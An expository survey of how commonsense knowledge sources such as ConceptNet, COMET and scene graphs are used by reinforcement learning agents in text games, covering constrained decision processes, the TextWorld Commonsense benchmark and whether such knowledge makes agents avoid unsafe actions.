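# Commonsense Knowledge and the Avoidance of Unsafe Actions in Text Games: Methods, Benchmarks and Limits

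## Text games, commonsense knowledge and unsafe actions

A text game is a computer program that simulates a world in words. The player reads a short description of a place, types a command such as "open mailbox", and reads the result. The genre became popular in the early 1980s with Infocom's Zork. Machine learning researchers now use these games to train and test agents, which are programs that choose the commands instead of a human. Some agents consult a store of ordinary facts while they play, such as that apples keep in refrigerators, keys open locks, and oil burns. These facts can help an agent waste fewer commands. They might also keep it from doing damage, since much of the damage one can do in a kitchen follows from facts like these.

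### How a text game runs

A text game keeps a complete record of its world, called the state, which includes where every object is, which doors are locked and what the player is carrying. The player never sees the state, only an observation, which is usually a description of one room and a line about the last command. The observation leaves out much that matters. A player who finds a locked blue chest has to remember whether there was a blue key a few rooms back, and the game may have printed the same word, "taken", when the player picked up the key as when they picked up an apple.

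For this reason, *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) treats a text game as a partially observable Markov decision process. In a decision process, an agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the command. "Partially observable" means that the agent acts on observations alone. The formal definition has seven parts: the states S, the probabilities T of moving between states after a command, the words A that make up commands, the observations Ω, the probabilities O that a state yields each observation, the reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

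In most text games, the reward is the score. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, playing many times and gradually choosing more often the commands that were followed by more reward. It tries to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], in which a point earned one turn later counts only γ times as much. Even along the best route, most games award points only about once every ten to twenty commands.

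An agent that builds four-word commands from a vocabulary of 700 words has 240 billion to choose from. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Interactive Fiction Games* that a game might be able to parse 100 million of these, and that perhaps a hundred would change anything. An admissible action is a command that the game will accept in its current state. TextWorld, the software library that Côté and colleagues built, can give the agent a list of admissible actions, so that it chooses a command instead of composing one. Jericho, the platform of Hausknecht and colleagues, compiles a similar list by brute force. It saves the game, tries a command, checks whether anything in the world changed, and restores the saved game.

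TextWorld generates games for which a researcher sets the number of rooms and objects and the length of the quest, and can reserve some object names for testing. *Affordance Extraction with an External Knowledge Database for Text-Based Simulated Environments* (2022) lists three kinds of goal in TextWorld games: cooking a meal, collecting coins and finding a treasure. TextWorld's 2018 version could not generate any character besides the player, so the agent had no other characters to harm. Jericho runs existing games written for human players, including Zork and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and gives a researcher far less control over what the agent encounters. These games were also very hard for the agents of the time. The best agent that Hausknecht and colleagues tested in 2019 averaged 10.7% of the maximum score over thirty-two games.

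### A kitchen with a burning pan

A small game, made up for illustration, opens with this text: "You are in the kitchen. Oil is burning in a pan on the stove. On the table are an apple, a jug of water and a slice of cake with Sam's name on it. The refrigerator is closed. A door leads east." The player earns one point for putting the apple where it belongs and one for emptying the jug. The discount factor is 0.9. The east door leads to a scullery with a sink. Both are in the game state but not in the opening text.

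TextWorld stores a state as a set of logical facts. A kitchen, for example, might be stored as at(player, kitchen), closed(refrigerator), on(apple, table) and in(water, jug). A command is a rule that removes some facts and adds others if its conditions hold. Opening the refrigerator requires the player to be in the same room as it, and replaces closed(refrigerator) with open(refrigerator).

| Turn | Command | Change in the state | Reward |
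|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open refrigerator | refrigerator goes from closed to open | 0 |
| 2 | take apple | apple moves from table to inventory | 0 |
| 3 | put apple in refrigerator | apple moves from inventory to refrigerator | 1 |
| 4 | take jug | jug moves from table to inventory | 0 |

On turn 5, the agent can pour the water on the pan, which empties the jug and earns the second point immediately. The oil also flares up and burns the player, but suppose the game deducts nothing for burns. The agent can instead go east and pour the water into the sink, which earns the same point one turn later. The first option is worth 1 and the second 0.9, so an agent that has learned well from reward alone will choose the first and burn itself.

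The agent could not learn from the task line that apples belong in refrigerators, but a knowledge graph can supply this fact. A knowledge graph is a set of facts written as triples, each with an entity, a relation and another entity, such as (apple, AtLocation, refrigerator). *Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues, 2020) uses this triple as its running example for TextWorld Commonsense, a set of house-tidying games.

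Their agents take such facts from ConceptNet, a free public knowledge graph of everyday concepts. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a graph with over 21 million links between more than 8 million terms in many languages. The links are sorted under 36 core relations, including UsedFor, CapableOf, HasProperty and Causes. Most of the links come from Wiktionary. Everyday facts, such as that a wheel is part of a car or that a car is for driving, come largely from volunteers and from games designed to collect such knowledge. Two features of the design matter for safety. First, the entries are words, so "lead" has a single entry for all its meanings. Second, no core relation means "is dangerous to", so anyone recording a danger has to use Causes, HasProperty or another general relation.

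Many agents also keep their own graph of what they have seen in the game, for instance (jug, on, table). General knowledge can fill gaps in this graph. Dambekodi, Frazier and colleagues (2020), in *Playing Text-Based Games with Common Sense*, describe commonsense knowledge as facts, beliefs and procedures that many people in a society share, and give the example of a bathroom whose description mentions no sink. An agent that knows what bathrooms contain can infer the sink and try to wash its hands. An agent in the constructed kitchen might likewise guess that there is a sink nearby.

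### Three senses of "unsafe"

An action can be unsafe in three senses. The plainest is that it causes physical harm, as pouring water on the pan does. The second is that it wrongs someone. Eating Sam's cake injures nobody, but to see that it wrongs Sam, an agent needs to know what a name on a slice of cake means as well as what cake is. The third is that it breaches a stated constraint. If the instructions say "Do not go east while the refrigerator is open," an agent that goes east with it open has broken a rule but perhaps done nothing else wrong. Researchers have built benchmarks for each sense. SCERL covers physical hazards, and Jiminy Cricket covers moral wrongs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduces HazardWorld, which gives the agent prohibitions in English, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on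 grass." An agent has to be told that rule because it could not infer it from knowledge about water and grass. Ordinary knowledge only helps it work out what the words cover.

An action can be unsafe in all three senses or, as in the kitchen example, in only some of them. A result about one sense therefore may not hold for the others.

Pointless actions differ from unsafe ones. Opening and closing the refrigerator ten times makes no progress but hurts nobody, and the game simply rejects "eat jug". The two kinds of action are easy to confuse because text games sometimes give a negative reward for lost progress. TextWorld has an optional intermediate reward that is positive when the last command shortened the way to the goal and negative when it lengthened it. In the constructed kitchen, this reward would be negative for the harmless act of taking the apple back out of the refrigerator but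 positive for the dangerous act of pouring water on burning oil.

Claims about commonsense can confuse efficiency with safety in the same way. Murugesan and colleagues reasonably argue that commonsense lets an agent prune implausible actions. Côté and colleagues give the example of a tree, which a player can probably climb or chop but not eat or drive. Researchers use the term "knowledge of affordances" for knowing which verbs go with which objects. This knowledge would rule out eating the jug but not pouring water into the pan, which is plausible because water pours and pans hold liquids. An agent that wastes fewer moves thanks to such knowledge is more efficient, but whether it is also safer has to be measured separately.

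### Where background knowledge is needed

Some unsafe commands are easy to recognize. *Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems* (Mei, Kabir and colleagues, 2022) sorts text that can lead to physical harm by the number of reasoning steps between the words and the injury. The paper is about advice that a digital assistant might give to a person, but its scheme carries over fairly well to text games, because a command in a game is much like advice that someone immediately follows.

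"Punch his face" is overtly unsafe because the verb is violent, and a list of violent words would catch it. "Pour water on a grease fire" is covertly unsafe. It contains no violent words, and a reader can recognize the danger only by knowing what water does to burning fat. Indirectly unsafe text leads to harm through a longer chain of events. One example is "she has no life", which injures nobody by itself but might contribute to harm if the person who hears it is already unwell. In the kitchen, "hit Sam" is overtly unsafe and "pour water on pan" is covertly unsafe, while telling Sam that nobody would miss him would be indirectly unsafe.

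Commonsense has most to contribute in the covert cases. The overt ones hardly need it, and the indirect ones depend on guesses about particular people that no list of general facts can settle. (There is a grey area here, and Mei and colleagues put ambiguous sentences on the indirect side because they are open to interpretation.)

They then consider why a system produces covertly unsafe text. It may lack information, as when it recommends putting a finger in a light bulb socket because it has no fact about electrocution. Sometimes the missing fact concerns one person, such as a nut allergy that makes almond milk dangerous for them though it is fine for most people. The system may also fail to account for an interaction between substances, such as bleach and rubbing alcohol, which produce chloroform when mixed. Or it may have false information, for instance that one should hold down a person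 who is having a seizure. Interactions are the difficult case for a game-playing agent. It can't identify the danger in pouring the alcohol if it has no record of pouring the bleach six turns earlier, and the current observation may no longer mention the bleach.

Mei and colleagues say that existing knowledge bases do not emphasise concepts related to human safety. They propose graphs of actions and their physical effects, with explicit "safe" and "unsafe" relations.

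### Reward and cost

An agent may know that the pan is dangerous and still have no reason to care. The usual way to give it one is to count harm separately from success. Alongside the reward R, each action then has a cost C, which is zero for most actions and positive for harmful or forbidden ones. The agent looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing commands, that solves the following problem:

maximise E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗC(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ h

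Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at turn t, and h is the limit on expected total cost. This is a constrained Markov decision process. Yang and colleagues use a version in which the cost and the limit both depend on an English sentence. The limit applies to an average over many plays, so a positive h allows harm in some of them. If costs are never negative and h is zero, the limit allows none.

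Subtracting a penalty from the reward would be simpler than setting a separate limit, but it prevents unsafe actions only if the penalty is large enough. In a new version of the kitchen example, without discounting, hurried play earns 10 points and causes one burn, while careful play earns 6 points and causes none. A limit of zero burns allows only the careful policy. With a penalty of λ points per burn, hurried play is worth 10 − λ. If the penalty is 3, hurried play is still worth 7, so the agent burns itself. If the penalty is 5, hurried play is worth only 5, so the agent plays carefully.

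A penalty can work, but only if it is above 4, and someone has to know that. If the game's author raises the bonus so that hurried play earns 15 points, the penalty of 5 leaves it at 10, and the burns return even though nobody changed the safety setting. The limit of zero still gives the careful policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that an agent may still choose a collision with a penalty of 100 if it expects enough reward elsewhere.

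Yang and colleagues warn that large negative rewards can destabilise training and produce an agent that does not move. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) likewise warns that too large a penalty can stop an agent from exploring enough, while too small a penalty can have hazardous consequences.

When the limit is above zero, there may be no penalty that makes the agent choose the best policy. Suppose the harm is broken plates instead of burns. As before, hurried play earns 10 points and careful play earns 6, but now hurried play breaks one plate and careful play breaks none. The owner accepts an average of one broken plate in every two plays, so h = 0.5. The best policy is to hurry half the time, which earns 8 points and breaks half a plate per play on average. With a penalty of λ per broken plate, an agent that hurries with probability p scores 6 + (4 − λ)p on average.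 Because this score is linear in p, it is highest at p = 1 when λ is below 4 and at p = 0 when λ is above 4. When λ is exactly 4, every p scores 6, so the agent has no reason to choose one half over any other value, including those that break too many plates.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, explains why this result does not depend on the particular numbers. A decision process with one reward always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, but one with a constraint may not. Combining the constrained quantity with the reward, even with the ideal weight, does not single out the optimal policy for the constrained problem.

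Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which no fixed penalty weight yields the right answer, even when it makes two solutions tie. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x no larger than some limit ε between 0 and 1. The answer is the x at which sin x equals ε. If the limit is replaced by a penalty c·sin x added to the objective, every c below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the limit, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary. At c = 1 these two solutions tie, and neither is the right answer. They recommend solving the constrained problem itself, with a method that suits its structure and scale. They illustrate this with the Lagrangian approach, which raises the penalty during training while the constraint is violated and lowers it when there is room to spare. They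 also object that lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a limit is a visible decision to permit more harm. They grant that a penalty is fine for a mere preference, and that a constraint met in training can fail on new data.

### The argument in five premises

The constrained problem separates what the agent should achieve from what it must not do, but it does not tell the agent in advance which actions carry a cost. An agent that learns purely by trial and error finds out about burns by getting burned. Commonsense knowledge could come in before the first burn. The argument that it makes agents safer has five premises:

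1. The harm follows from ordinary facts about entities and their relations.
2. A source that the agent can consult holds those facts.
3. The agent finds the fact that applies.
4. The fact changes the agent's action even when reward points the other way.
5. All this holds for objects, hazards and games that the agent has not met.

If all five premises are true, an agent with access to commonsense knowledge will avoid harmful actions that an agent without it would take, even in places where nobody trained it. If any premise fails for a given hazard, the other four do not protect the agent from that hazard.

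In the kitchen, premise 1 is that the burn follows from how water and burning oil behave and from a person standing next to them. Premise 2 requires the source, which may be a knowledge graph or a language model, to contain the fact about water on burning oil, since knowing that pans are for frying doesn't help. Premise 3 requires the agent to pick out that fact, on the turn when it matters, from everything the source contains about water, jugs, pans and stoves. Premise 4 requires the agent to go east on turn 5, even though this harmless command is worth 0.9 and the harmful one is worth 1. Premise 5 covers three increasingly difficult changes: a deep fryer instead of a pan, a toaster in the bath instead of a fire, and a different game with its own rooms, vocabulary and scoring.

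## Agents that look up relations between objects

Murugesan and colleagues designed an agent that consults ConceptNet on every turn of a text game. They wanted it to tidy houses in fewer moves, and their games have no penalty for harm. Their results still bear on premise 2 (the source holds the relevant fact) and premise 3 (the agent finds it), because an agent that can't find out where a cap belongs is unlikely to find out what water does to burning oil.

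### From a room description to a command

On each turn, the agent of Murugesan and colleagues uses spaCy, a language-processing library, to pick out the noun phrases in the game's text. It matches each phrase to the longest part of it that has an entry in ConceptNet, and adds these entries to a list of everything it has seen so far in the game, including what it is carrying. It then fetches from ConceptNet links between the listed entries. The entries and links form a subgraph, a small piece of the knowledge graph, which grows as the agent sees more of the house.

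The agent also represents each word of the text as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. A recurrent network takes in these vectors one at a time and condenses the whole observation into one vector. A second recurrent network combines this vector with earlier observations into a vector s, which represents the game's history. The agent encodes each admissible action i in the same way, as a vector aᵢ.

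A graph attention network then processes the subgraph. Each entry starts with a vector from Numberbatch, a set of word vectors derived from ordinary text and ConceptNet. The network updates each entry's vector with a weighted mix of its neighbours' vectors, using weights learned during training. If a link joins "apple" to "refrigerator", the updated vector for "apple" is partly based on the vector for "refrigerator". Murugesan and colleagues also add a dummy entry that the agent can attend to when no fact is relevant.

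The next step, co-attention, relates the subgraph to the words on the screen. For a word with vector hᵢ and a graph entry with vector zⱼ, the agent computes a similarity:

Sᵢⱼ = w · [zⱼ; hᵢ; zⱼ ∘ hᵢ]

The semicolons join vectors end to end, ∘ multiplies two vectors element by element, and w is a vector of learned weights. The agent uses these similarities to mix information from the most relevant words into each graph entry. The entry for "apple" then reflects the particular apple on this table as well as apples in general.

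Finally, the agent scores every admissible action. It compares the history and the action with each graph entry, then averages the entries, giving more weight to those that match better. The result is a vector gᵢ that summarizes the facts relevant to action i. For "put apple in refrigerator", a well-trained agent should give most weight to "apple" and "refrigerator". The agent joins the three vectors into rᵢ = [s; gᵢ; aᵢ], and a small network turns rᵢ into a score. The agent then converts the scores into probabilities and takes the most probable action.

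Murugesan and colleagues trained the agent with advantage actor-critic, a method in which one part of the network chooses commands and another estimates the expected reward. Commands that turn out better than the estimate become more likely. The agent has no built-in rule for following links, so a link affects what it does only to the extent that using such links has earned points in training.

### Three ways of fetching facts

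ConceptNet is too large to fetch whole, so the agent needs a rule for what to fetch. Murugesan and colleagues compare three. "Direct Connections" fetches every link between two things the agent has seen. "Contextual Direct Connections" keeps only the links between objects and containers, counting whatever the agent is carrying as an object and everything else as a container. "Neighborhood" fetches everything linked to anything the agent has seen, including things the game has never mentioned.

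The kitchen with the burning pan shows how they differ. Suppose the agent has picked up the apple and the jug of water, and that the knowledge graph holds just six triples about the things in the room. (These are invented for the example, apart from the one about apples and refrigerators.)

| Triple | Direct | Contextual | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| (apple, AtLocation, refrigerator) | fetched | fetched | fetched |
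| (pan, AtLocation, stove) | fetched | left out | fetched |
| (water, AtLocation, jug) | fetched | left out | fetched |
| (apple, IsA, fruit) | left out | left out | fetched |
| (oil, HasProperty, flammable) | left out | left out | fetched |
| (water, UsedFor, putting out fires) | left out | left out | fetched |

As intended, the contextual rule drops the fact linking the pan and the stove because the agent is carrying neither, drops the one linking the water and the jug because it is carrying both, and keeps the one fact that earns a point. However, it fetches nothing about fire. The neighbourhood rule fetches the fact that water puts fires out, which is true of burning paper but dangerous to apply to burning oil.

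A graph with more facts might not solve the problem. In the game's text, "Oil is burning in a pan on the stove", the agent looks up only the noun phrases "oil", "a pan" and "the stove". The recurrent network still receives the verb "burning", but the agent fetches the same facts about oil that it would fetch if the oil were in a bottle.

The contextual rule did best over three runs on the medium-difficulty training games, with its clearest advantage over the direct rule, so Murugesan and colleagues used it for their main results. It is a sensible choice for tidying, but it makes the lookup specific to that task. Someone who wanted the agent to avoid hazards would have to decide again which kinds of link to keep.

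### A benchmark of untidy houses

In TextWorld Commonsense (TWC), objects start in the wrong places around a house, and the agent has to put them where they belong. The dataset covers 8 types of room and 928 entities, of which 56 are furniture or other places to put things and 872 are objects. The objects come from 190 basic items with adjectives added, such as "clean red dress". Murugesan and colleagues took the items from vocabulary pages for learners of English. They avoided building the games from ConceptNet because an agent that consulted ConceptNet could then have looked up the answers.

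Murugesan and colleagues also asked ten annotators whether the answers in TWC made sense. Each goal in TWC consists of an object, a room and a place in that room. At least three annotators judged each of 205 goals, and they called the place reasonable in 669 of 700 judgements. They also judged 97 wrong answers, which the researchers had made hard to reject by choosing places similar to the right one. The annotators rejected these in 253 of 300 judgements. In the other 47, about one in six, they accepted the supposedly wrong place, so an agent may sometimes lose a point for a choice that a person would accept.

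The games have three levels:

| Level | Objects | Objects to find | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 2 or 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Hard | 6 or 7 | 5 to 7 | 1 or 2 |

The agent starts each game holding the objects it doesn't have to find. It earns one point for putting an object in its place and nothing for picking it up. The game ends after 50 moves if the agent has not finished.

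In one easy game that Murugesan and colleagues describe, the agent is in a laundry room with a washing machine, a clothes drier, a shelf, a work table and a bench. A pair of dirty gray underpants is on the work table. The agent should put them in the washing machine, and the drier is wrong only because they are dirty. As Murugesan and colleagues point out, no single fact about underpants settles this, and the agent has to combine what it knows about underpants with what it knows about dirt. Hazards often depend on a combination of facts too. For example, oil in a pan is an ordinary part of cooking but becomes an emergency when it is burning.

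Each level has a training set and two test sets. One test set uses the same objects as training. The other uses only objects the agent has never handled, drawn from the third of the basic items that Murugesan and colleagues held back. IBM's public code page, *TextWorld Commonsense (TWC)*, offers 45 ready-made games. *STARLING* (2024), a later paper that uses the benchmark, reports five training games and five evaluation games per level. With only five games in a set, one unusual game can change the average considerably.

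To get a human baseline, Murugesan and colleagues had 16 people play 104 games between them, choosing each move from a drop-down list of the possible actions.

### What the lookup added

Each agent trained for 100 episodes, and the figures are averages over ten runs. The score is the share of available points that the agent earned. Each table cell lists the number of moves, where fewer is better, and then the score. "Familiar" objects appeared in training, and "new" objects were held out of it.

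| Player | Easy, familiar | Easy, new | Medium, familiar | Medium, new | Hard, familiar | Hard, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 17.6 / 0.86 | 19.9 / 0.79 | 38.0 / 0.74 | 43.7 / 0.52 | 49.2 / 0.54 | 50.0 / 0.27 |
| Text + lookup | 14.2 / 0.89 | 19.1 / 0.83 | 34.7 / 0.78 | 41.0 / 0.56 | 48.5 / 0.51 | 50.0 / 0.28 |
| Numberbatch, no lookup | 11.8 / 0.96 | 19.8 / 0.81 | 27.1 / 0.85 | 34.5 / 0.80 | 44.2 / 0.57 | 50.0 / 0.29 |
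| Numberbatch + lookup | 14.4 / 0.93 | 20.8 / 0.83 | 25.1 / 0.87 | 33.4 / 0.71 | 43.3 / 0.45 | 50.0 / 0.25 |
| Numberbatch + hand-picked facts | 13.4 / 0.92 | 18.2 / 0.83 | 23.5 / 0.91 | 30.1 / 0.84 | 42.9 / 0.52 | 50.0 / 0.22 |
| Humans (moves) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 15.0 | 17.7 |
| Fewest possible moves | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 15.0 | 14.6 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of the lookup. The agent with the lookup needs slightly fewer moves and usually scores slightly higher. Murugesan and colleagues write that the agent with commonsense beats the text-only agent "in all cases", which is a bit too strong, because on hard games with familiar objects the lookup agent scores 0.51 and the text-only agent scores 0.54. Three of their other text-only agents also outscore the lookup agent in some conditions. BERT, a language model that they did not tune for the task, scores 0.88 on medium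 games with familiar objects. On easy games with new objects, KG-A2C, which builds a graph from the game's own text, scores 0.87, and DRRN scores 0.84. In every column, the difference in score between the first two rows is smaller than the larger of the two agents' standard deviations across runs.

Numberbatch made a bigger difference. The agent in the third row looks up no facts. Murugesan and colleagues only replaced its ordinary word vectors with Numberbatch vectors, and its score on medium games with new objects rose from 0.52 to 0.80. Adding the lookup to this agent lowered the score in four of the six columns, including that one. Much of ConceptNet's benefit therefore seems to have come from its influence on the word vectors, and rather little from looking up facts during play.

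For easy games with familiar objects, the summary on IBM's code page lists scores of 0.86 for a "Text" agent and 0.93 for a "Text + Commonsense" agent. The second agent uses Numberbatch as well as the lookup, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lookup. An agent with Numberbatch but no lookup scored 0.96.

The distinction between word vectors and facts matters for safety. Numberbatch can help with an object that the agent has never handled, since the object's vector will be close to those of related things, but closeness is a poor guide to danger. Bleach and rubbing alcohol are both used for cleaning, so their vectors would tend to be close, but an agent couldn't learn from this that it shouldn't mix them.

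New objects also hurt the lookup agent as much as the text-only one. On medium games, both lost 0.22 between familiar and new objects. Murugesan and colleagues had some reason to hope for better, since knowledge graphs had helped with similar changes in other language tasks. They call the problem an open challenge. Introducing new objects is the mildest kind of change that premise 5 covers, because the task, rooms and scoring stay the same.

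Later agents have used language models to do better on the medium level. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, trained two sizes of the language model Flan-T5 on medium TWC games. Both finished more than 90% of games, up from at most 45% before training, but they finished notably fewer when given the same information in a different format. *STARLING* describes an agent that does better than a text-only agent at all three levels after practising on 75 games written with the help of a language model. Other researchers have used the benchmark to test agents that learn explicit rules.

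### Does ConceptNet have the answer?

The lookup's weak effect could mean that ConceptNet lacks the facts or that the agent fails to pick them out. An appendix by Murugesan and colleagues helps to separate these explanations by counting the links, or hops, in ConceptNet between each object and its proper place. A single triple gives the answer for 12.2% of the pairs. The place is within two hops of the object for 42.7% of them and within three for 66.1%. The remaining third are further apart, even though 85.9% of the things in TWC match exactly one entry in ConceptNet.

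So premise 2 is only loosely true even for household locations, which ConceptNet's volunteers recorded in quantity. ConceptNet has an entry for nearly everything in the games, but it directly links only about one in eight pairs of an object and its right place. For the rest, the agent has to combine several relations. To place a cap on the hat rack, for instance, it has to use the facts that a cap is related to a head, a head is related to a hat, and a hat belongs on a hat rack. There is no comparable count for hazards here, and the figures for locations give no reason to assume that hazards are covered better.

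The contextual rule fetches only direct links between things the agent has seen. The chain from cap to hat rack passes through "head" and "hat", so the agent won't get it in a corridor whose description mentions neither. The neighbourhood rule reaches further but retrieves much more irrelevant information. Premises 2 and 3 therefore conflict, because searching further makes the agent more likely to reach the right fact but also makes that fact harder to pick out.

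Murugesan and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing the facts by hand. They extracted the shortest sensible paths between each object and its proper place, and pruned the result. They warn that such graphs may contain errors or lack useful information, and that nobody should treat them as a gold standard. The hand-picked facts helped on medium games, where the score with new objects rose from 0.71 to 0.84, but they helped much less elsewhere. Even on medium games with new objects, the agent with hand-picked facts took 30 moves, while people took 4.4. Some of that gap must come from how the agent uses the facts.

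A little evidence suggests that the agent attends to relevant concepts. In one medium game, with climbing shoes and two caps to put away, a map of the agent's attention over the subgraph shows weight on "shoe", "hat" and "hat rack". But this is one game, chosen as an illustration, and attention to a concept does not show that the concept changed which action the agent chose.

### When more knowledge made the agent worse

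*Enhancing Text-based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues, 2020) had already suggested that an agent can have too many facts. In its experiment, the agent tidied a single kitchen with ten objects to put away and five distractors. The researchers built the game from ConceptNet, so that knowledge graph was certain to contain useful facts. One version of the agent had all the commonsense links between the game's objects from the start, while another received links only for objects it had already seen or handled.

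The agent that received the graph gradually did better than both the agent that received it all at once and a text-only agent. The researchers believe that the full graph overwhelmed the agent and made its exploration noisy, while the gradual supply kept it focused on the objects in front of it. This fits the result, but they did not test it separately, and the evidence comes from one game over five runs. The graph they show has just over twenty entries and a similar number of links. If a graph that small can distract an agent, one that includes the neighbours of every object in a real house will also cause problems.

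The researchers also tried cooking games, in which the agent had to collect one ingredient from the room it was in. The best agent in these games had no commonsense knowledge, but it had a complete and accurate graph of the current game, taken from TextWorld's own record of the state. The researchers explain that the game picks ingredients at random, so general knowledge about food doesn't help predict what the recipe requires. They describe this as a negative result. Commonsense knowledge helps when the game's designer has followed common sense, but accurate information about the current state can help more.

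For safety, the agent should have the warning before it touches anything. Supplying commonsense knowledge gradually could achieve this if the agent sees the hazard before it acts. It would fail when one of the objects that create the danger is out of sight, for example when the agent lights the stove before it has noticed the gas canister behind the door.

### Guessing what a bathroom contains

ConceptNet can only return triples that are already in it. COMET is a neural network trained on such triples that generates new ones. Given a sentence, it produces short phrases that people would likely infer from it. Dambekodi and colleagues added COMET to KG-A2C, the agent that builds a graph of the game from the text it reads, and called the result COMET-A2C. They used one type of inference, HasA, which covers what a thing or place has.

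They tested it in *9:05*, a game in which the player has to get up, shower, dress and drive to work. Reaching an ending takes 25 to 30 specific commands in order, and the game awards its only point at the end. No agent could learn from this single reward, so the researchers added a point for each of several earlier steps. An agent with 2 points has entered the bathroom, and one with 6 has got into the shower.

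KG-A2C got stuck in the bathroom. COMET-A2C and Q\*BERT both reliably got past the shower and reached the stage where the player drives to work. Q\*BERT asks a language model questions about the room and adds the answers to its graph. A fourth agent used a language model to favour commands that plausibly follow from earlier ones, and on average it did about as badly as KG-A2C.

In a second test, the researchers deleted every mention of the sink, toilet and shower from the description of the bathroom, though the objects were still there and the player had to use all three. Neither KG-A2C nor the agent that favoured plausible commands scored more than 2 points. COMET-A2C and Q\*BERT inferred the unmentioned objects and finished the bathroom tasks, although COMET-A2C took longer to learn.

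This sharp difference arises because KG-A2C discards any command that mentions something absent from its graph. If the graph has no shower, the agent cannot consider getting into one. COMET adds the shower, which makes the command available.

This is probably the clearest success for commonsense among the agents in this section, because the deletion isolates the effect of the knowledge. It supports premise 3 for one kind of fact. But HasA inferences cover which objects are present, not what happens when the agent uses them, and inferring an object adds dangerous commands to the agent's options along with useful ones.

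*9:05* also suits the method unusually well, as Dambekodi and colleagues say, because it consists almost entirely of everyday places and routines. Most other games in the Jericho collection are stranger. In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that every language model they tested averaged below 15% on the Jericho games, although the best ones scored above 75% on each of four sets of synthetic games.

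### Consulting common sense only when unsure

*Fire Burns, Sword Cuts* (Ryu, Shareghi and colleagues, 2022) presents CommExpl, a method that uses COMET to reorder the commands an agent is considering rather than to change the agent's picture of the world. CommExpl writes the last command as a sentence about a person, such as "PersonX move rug", and adds the game's reply. COMET generates what that person would have needed or intended. CommExpl then rates how well each candidate command fits as something the person would want to do next, or as an effect of the situation.

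The total score for a command has three parts:

φ = γₐφₐ + γᵥₐφᵥₐ + γᵥφᵥ

Here φₐ is the agent's own preference for the command, φᵥₐ is how well the command follows from one of COMET's inferences, and φᵥ is how plausible that inference is. The γ values are weights, which the researchers set to 0.8, 0.7 and 1. For each command, the method uses the inference that gives the highest total.

CommExpl consults COMET only when the agent's uncertainty is above the median of the last 1,000 measurements. It measures uncertainty by how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the possible commands. The researchers reason that an agent that has already learned how to score gains nothing from advice that doesn't take the score into account.

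They compared KG-A2C with and without CommExpl on nine Jericho games. The scores are averages over the whole of training.

| Game | KG-A2C | With CommExpl | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ztuu | 5.0 | 6.9 | +38% |
| zork1 | 24.7 | 30.7 | +24% |
| zork3 | 0.069 | 0.083 | +20% |
| spirit | 1.8 | 2.1 | +17% |
| enchanter | 19.6 | 19.6 | 0% |
| balances | 9.9 | 9.8 | −1% |
| ludicorp | 16.6 | 16.4 | −1% |
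| reverb | 4.8 | 4.5 | −6% |
| library | 12.4 | 11.5 | −7% |

All four gains are in fantasy adventures. The three games with everyday settings (library, ludicorp and reverb) gained nothing or lost a little, although one would expect commonsense knowledge to help most there. Ryu and colleagues suspect that this happened because they tuned the method on zork1.

When the researchers gave COMET's output more weight than the agent's own, or used it on every turn, the agent lost what it had already learned. Using COMET also made training take three to ten times as long, because it had to generate about 1,200 pieces of text per step.

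One of the paper's examples comes close to the avoidance of harm. In zork3, the player is in the dark, and the game warns that a grue, a monster that lives in dark places, is likely to eat them. The agent ranks "put down lamp" first on its own, but with CommExpl it ranks "turn on lamp" first, as a careful person would. The knowledge that lamps help in the dark caused the change. But this is a single example, chosen for illustration, and the game had already stated the danger explicitly.

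CommExpl measures how natural a command would be for a person in that situation. Its commands became more like ordinary English in all nine games, as measured by a separate language model. A natural command is often also a safe one, as with the lamp, but throwing water on a grease fire is both natural and dangerous. The paper's title names two physical dangers, but the researchers used only COMET's inferences about what people need, intend and want, and what happens to them. They left out its knowledge of physical objects.

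### Facts from photographs

Pictures of tidy rooms may be a better source than a graph of general concepts, such as ConceptNet, for an agent that needs to know where things go. In *Commonsense Knowledge from Scene Graphs for Textual Environments*, Tanaka, Kimura and Tatsubori (2022) replaced ConceptNet with Visual Genome, a collection of images in which people have labelled the objects and their relations. A photograph of a kitchen might supply the triple (fork, in, dishwasher).

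They counted 662,934 distinct triples in Visual Genome and 298,394 in the part of ConceptNet that they compared. The difference in relevance is larger, as they found 58,005 pairs of things in Visual Genome similar to the pairs in Murugesan and colleagues' hand-picked facts, compared with 11,550 in ConceptNet.

They then ran the TWC agent with each source, using ordinary word vectors throughout so that Numberbatch would not give ConceptNet an advantage. On easy games with new objects, the agent scored 0.91 with photographs and 0.88 with ConceptNet. On medium games with new objects, it scored 0.55 with photographs and 0.50 with ConceptNet. On medium games with familiar objects, it scored lower with photographs (0.58) than with ConceptNet (0.65). An agent that trained with ConceptNet first and photographs afterwards scored 0.63 on medium games with new objects, the best of the four agents they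 compared, but it trained for 200 episodes and the others for 100. All the agents struggled on the hard level.

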